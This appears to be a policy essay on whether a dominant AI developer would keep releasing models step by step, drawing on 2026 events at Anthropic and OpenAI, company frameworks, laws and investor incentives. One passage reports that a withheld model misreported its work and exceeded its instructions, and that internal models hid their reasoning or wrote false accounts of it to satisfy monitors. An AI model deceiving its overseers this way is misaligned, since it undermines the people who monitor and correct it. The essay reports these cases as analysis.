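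After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that morning, but the rise is weak evidence of what the pretraining delay will cost. The delay had been public for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Investors may also reward caution in a company whose customers worry about rogue agents.

### Does pressure from rivals always force a release?

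GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's restraint does not depend on a secure lead. OpenAI held the model back even though it was finished, its launch was planned for the following month and a competitor released a new product on the same day. The September pause also supports this conclusion, because OpenAI lost research time as well as sales while Anthropic kept shipping. OpenAI had no secure lead in either case. Accidents, lawsuits and the risk of worse accidents better explain its restraint, together with whatever concern for safety its managers have.

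The release of GPT-6 Astra points to a weaker claim about competitive pressure. OpenAI still restricted the model's most dangerous ability, but the pressure may well have shortened the time between discovering that ability and selling the model.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos supports the idea that a lead lets a developer wait. Anthropic held the model back while it was several months ahead and released it at about the time OpenAI caught up. Johnson took the November essay to mean that Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors passed it. If so, rivals limit how long Anthropic will wait, and without them it could wait longer.

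The November delays are harder to classify. Amodei did not claim a secure lead when he announced them, and by his account US rivals were a few months apart at most. That counts against the claim that pressure always forces release. But a company gives up less by waiting when the other leading company has slowed down too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn as Anthropic was giving up. The commenter also suspected that US companies had become less worried about Chinese developers, partly because they had made it harder to train other models on their models' answers. GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers were still a concern in hacking, although Anthropic compared it with Mythos, and by October Anthropic had much stronger models.

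A secure leader would probably wait longer than either company did in 2026, but waiting longer is different from never releasing. Suppose that each extra month of waiting avoids harm worth h, because the safeguards improve, and frees computing worth v for internal use. It also postpones sales worth s and loses customers worth c to rivals. The developer should wait as long as

h + v > s + c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that h starts at 10 and halves every month, and that v is 1, s is 2 and c is 3. In the first month, the developer gains 11 by waiting and loses 5, so it waits. After one month the gain is 6, still more than 5. After two months it is 3.5, and the developer releases the model. Without rivals, c is zero, so the developer loses only 2 by waiting and releases after four months instead of two. But if the freed computing is worth 3 a month instead of 1, it alone outweighs the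 postponed sales, and a developer without rivals never releases the model, however good its safeguards become.

Both companies gave the first kind of reason in 2026, saying they were waiting for better safeguards or better behaviour. A leader who sincerely held that reason would release its models late. Neither company has published anything that shows how much the second kind of reason, the value of using the models internally, influenced its decisions. METR's estimate suggests that this value was already large at Anthropic.

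### Smaller circles, or no release at all

OpenAI's written doctrine allows for most of what happened in 2026. The company said in March 2025 that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, and both Mythos and Astra's full hacking abilities went to such users first. On this reading, the companies still release stronger models step by step and learn from each of them, but they start with fewer users and wait longer before expanding access. As a result, they learn less about misuse, because the first users are vetted, and everyone else has to rely on reports about the model.

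In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than anything the public could use. Researchers disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

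These sources were anonymous, and their number doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with them or how many thought the problem could be solved. Neither company's reply was a denial. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly. Six days later, Amodei announced the pause on new frontier models.

If companies don't release their strongest models, the public will know them mainly by their results. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Some insiders want the companies to keep the most capable models internal and offer outsiders access through products for business and science. OpenAI proposed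 something similar in 2025, when it wrote of releasing what an AI makes "rather than the AI itself". Under such a policy, the capability overhang that Altman warned against in 2023 would keep growing.

Which future is more likely depends partly on what makes a model dangerous. With Mythos and Astra, the companies mainly feared that malicious people would misuse the models. Choosing users carefully reduces that danger, and companies can admit more users as safeguards improve, as Anthropic hopes its classifiers will allow. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour, and choosing trustworthy users does not make a model report honestly or stay within its instructions. Mills' sources described worse signs of the same problem in the most advanced internal models, such as hiding their reasoning or writing a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

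Keeping a model inside the company does little to reduce this second danger, because the company's own staff use it too. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one of its models, so for a time its own staff did not have full access either.

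## What besides rivals could keep a leader releasing gradually?

Nobody could have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos in February 2026, or OpenAI to sell GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A leader with no close rival would be just as free to withhold a model, and would not have to worry about losing customers. If it kept releasing models step by step, the reason would have to be something else, such as its own promises, the law, outside evaluators, or pressure from customers and investors. Most of these can delay a release or make a company reveal what it has built, but almost none can make it release a model to the public.

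### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the terms to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

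This promise applies to a company that is behind, so it wouldn't affect a leader's decisions about release. If rivals made the same promise and kept it, they would stop competing and the leader's position would become more secure. The promise would also be hard to apply, because OpenAI would have to judge another company's chances largely from models it couldn't see. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Not For Private Gain's *November update* listed the promise as still standing, along with the rest of the Charter. Altman did not repeat it in his April 2026 principles.

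OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. That passage was about research papers, but a company could treat models the same way, telling the public more about the technology while giving them less access to it. OpenAI came closest to promising wide access when it committed to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". A company could keep its best model private, sell medicines the model designed, and claim to be benefiting everyone, though critics could say it was concentrating power.

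The clearest commitment to gradual release is in the April principles, where Altman wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". But he also included a principle of adaptability, which says that OpenAI expects to change its positions as it learns and will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. A leader that stopped releasing models could therefore still follow the principles if it published an explanation.

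OpenAI's safety framework makes its caution depend partly on rivals. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

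These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power. That extra computing power is a handicap for a company in a close race if its rivals monitor less, but a secure leader could easily spare it.

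Anthropic's policy depends on rivals more directly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In November, it went further than this policy requires by delaying its next model's training while, by its own account, rivals were only months behind.

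Both policies allow a company to be less careful because of its rivals. Without rivals, OpenAI's clause would never apply, and Anthropic would have the lead that its policy requires for a pause. A company that followed either policy would be more likely to hold back a risky model if it had a secure lead than if it were in a close race. But neither policy requires the company to release a model that passes its tests.

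### OpenAI's statement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI wanted an industry "in which many companies can succeed" rather than a race with one winner, according to the passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

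OpenAI's position had changed since April, when Altman wanted AI in the hands of as many people as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that he did not present a range of competing providers as an alternative to control by a few companies. A dominant OpenAI could have met the April goal by giving everyone access to its own product, but that would not satisfy the November statement's preference for many successful companies. However, that preference does not commit OpenAI to sharing its technology or slowing down if the others fall behind.

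OpenAI also described rivals as an obstacle to caution. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that it had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It therefore asked for shared standards, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. A secure leader could set the pace by itself, and would lose only time, sales and research by pausing.

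The statement proposes two standards. Developers should limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They should also show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

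These standards govern what a company builds rather than who can use it, but they could still keep the capability overhang small. Iterative deployment does this by giving the public stronger models, while a limit on development keeps the strongest models from getting too far ahead. If a leader stopped improving its internal models at a threshold, the public could catch up even if releases were slow. But the limit wouldn't give anyone experience of using the models.

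OpenAI promised to keep publishing a measure of its progress called *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Suppose the model assigns probability p_i to the i-th word that actually comes next, in a text of N words. Then

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i, and perplexity = e^L

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. In practice, models predict pieces of words called tokens, and different models divide text differently, so developers can't simply compare their scores.

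Pachocki, who proposed the measure, admitted that publishing it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the release but notes that the score covers only pretraining. The score differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more after additional training taught it to reason. The score then improves greatly up to GPT-6.2, with a further gap between that model and OpenAI's next internal one.

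If a leader were withholding models, the public would need to know that last gap. But the score doesn't show what the unreleased model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A power company could learn from the score that a stronger model exists, but not whether that model can break into its network.

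### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei published his essay the same day as OpenAI's statement. OpenAI asked for shared standards, while he wanted a law, because companies can abandon voluntary commitments. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that a single company that broke its word could endanger the public even if most others operated safely. If one company had a secure lead, its broken commitments would matter most.

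| Principle | What it would require | Effect on a model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or deploying it internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | Applies before any release |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties | The government could block internal training or use, as well as sale |
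| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders | They could check safety practices inside the company |
| Speed limit | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help to improve later ones | Delays its use in AI research |
| Pacing | Power to block training or deployment when capability passes a threshold without better safeguards | Could halt it altogether |

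None of these would require a company to release a model, but they might change whether it benefits from withholding one. Amodei's proposals would impose many of the same burdens on internal and released models, so a leader could no longer avoid them by keeping a model to itself.

The waiting period would also reduce what a leader gains by keeping a new model to itself. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a secure leader released its model if the computing power freed by withholding it was worth less than 2. That power was worth 4 when the model could do useful research and 1 when the model was of little use internally. Suppose the next model is six months away and the law forbids research use for the first three. The freed computing power is then worth 2.5 on average, so the leader still withholds the model. If the next model is only four months away, the average falls to 1.75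 and the leader releases. A waiting period would therefore encourage release most when new models arrive quickly, provided the company couldn't get around it by using a slightly weaker model for research.

If a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, Lifland and his colleagues expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. They support the idea but want a longer wait. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI objects that Amodei's proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

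Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, also quoted in Common Dreams, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have backed was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and left the government little power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing that promise by writing the strong bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

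Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules than any federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he thinks liability is not enough. Liability gives a leader no reason to release a model. A product used by millions can harm more people than a model kept inside the company, so the threat of lawsuits would usually favour caution or a smaller release.

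The proposals also face political obstacles. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It is strictest for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework covering how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send nonpublic summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

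Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring may also count. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they make it available to others, so a leader that withheld its models would still have to give the state some information but would tell the public less.

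New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later replaced it with a text much closer to California's, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Even the stricter version would only have prevented releases, without requiring a leader to release gradually.

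The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. The act's introductory text excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A leader could therefore sell an older model in Europe and use a much stronger one in its own research with few legal duties. It might face a dispute if the stronger model wrote most of the code for products sold there.

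OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. The company relies on its voluntary Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law, so it can rewrite the rules for much of its internal use.

A government that cares mainly about staying ahead may also come to prefer that a leader keep its best models private. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes US regulation as heading towards longer delays before release. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might stay the same or even widen.

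### The White House accord and evaluators inside the company

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, outsiders can criticise a company for breaking it, but a court would not enforce it. It also works partly because each company can see whether the others comply. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that voluntary commitments are not enough.

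Embedded evaluators could reveal much more about a leader. These outside experts work within a company with access close to an employee's, so they can examine models that no other outsiders have seen. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman replied that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By November, Anthropic had begun working with them.

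Evaluators could check whether a company keeps to a waiting period, when it starts training a model, and how its staff use that model afterwards. They could also warn a regulator if the strongest internal model were far ahead of anything on sale. But while access is voluntary, the company chooses its evaluators and can restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence that METR had found especially informative. A secure leader would also have less reason to admit evaluators, because no competitor with a better reputation could embarrass it. Amodei's law would require every frontier developer to admit them, but they would still have no power to make a developer release a model.

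### Why a warning is not the same as experience

Disclosure can preserve some of the intended benefits of iterative deployment. If an evaluator reports that an unreleased model can find flaws in power station software, engineers can start repairing the software without having the model. Similarly, policymakers could learn about voice cloning from OpenAI's private demonstrations.

Lessons from ordinary use are harder to replace, because many come from people doing things no tester would try. For example, OpenAI learned how a Cambodian scam centre organised its work only because the scammers could open accounts.

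Numbers matter too. If a harmful behaviour affects one user in 100,000 and each of 100 evaluators uses the model as one ordinary person would, the chance that at least one of them meets it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, against 95 per cent for the 300,000 ordinary users in the earlier estimate. Evaluators look for faults deliberately and can run automated tests, so they will do much better than this at finding faults they have thought of. They can also study things that customers never see, such as how a model behaves when it works alone for days inside the company. But they can't observe how a teenager's friendships change after a year of talking to it, or how a whole profession adjusts to it.

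Warnings may also fail to make people act. The public largely ignored the model behind ChatGPT until it could try the chatbot, and Sutskever argues for showing people AI for the same reason. If a leader published every test result but released no models, only specialists might prepare. A small public release, even of a weaker model, could help if it showed people where the technology was going.

### Customers, staff and shareholders

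Customers can push a company to release, but much of their power comes from being able to switch to a competitor. When OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026, some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, according to Euronews (2026). Without a comparable product, they could only have used a weaker model or given up chatbots.

Without rivals, customers would still want a better model, and a secure leader could charge a high price for it. But serving customers uses chips that the company's researchers also need. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra was straining its capacity. A company willing to do that to protect its existing service might also turn customers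 away to keep chips for its research.

Staff have some influence even without an equally advanced competitor, because they can resign or start a rival company. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google after it refused to release their chatbot. Amodei describes a related pressure, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure depends on companies competing for the same people. Staff may also oppose release, since many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now think their strongest unreleased models are too dangerous for the public.

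Shareholders have the most consistent interest in sales. Before listing its shares, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). A company with a secure lead would still have to pay for chips and staff, and investors who want profits soon would dislike a model that earns nothing.

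Whether investors would want a leader to release its model depends partly on how impatient they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader could earn 4 now by selling the model, or 6 in three years by withholding it to speed up its research. Investors who require a return of 10 per cent a year would value the later payment at 6/1.1³, or about 4.5 today, so they would prefer to wait. Investors who require 20 per cent would value it at about 3.5 and would want the company to sell now. Many investors would demand the higher return because AI research is uncertain.

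However, investors who push for sales don't necessarily want small steps, long intervals or careful study of what users do. They would be just as happy with one large, profitable launch, and they might accept a much weaker public model if customers kept paying for it. Anthropic's directors have some legal room to resist them because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. They could equally use that room to release slowly for the public's sake or to release nothing.
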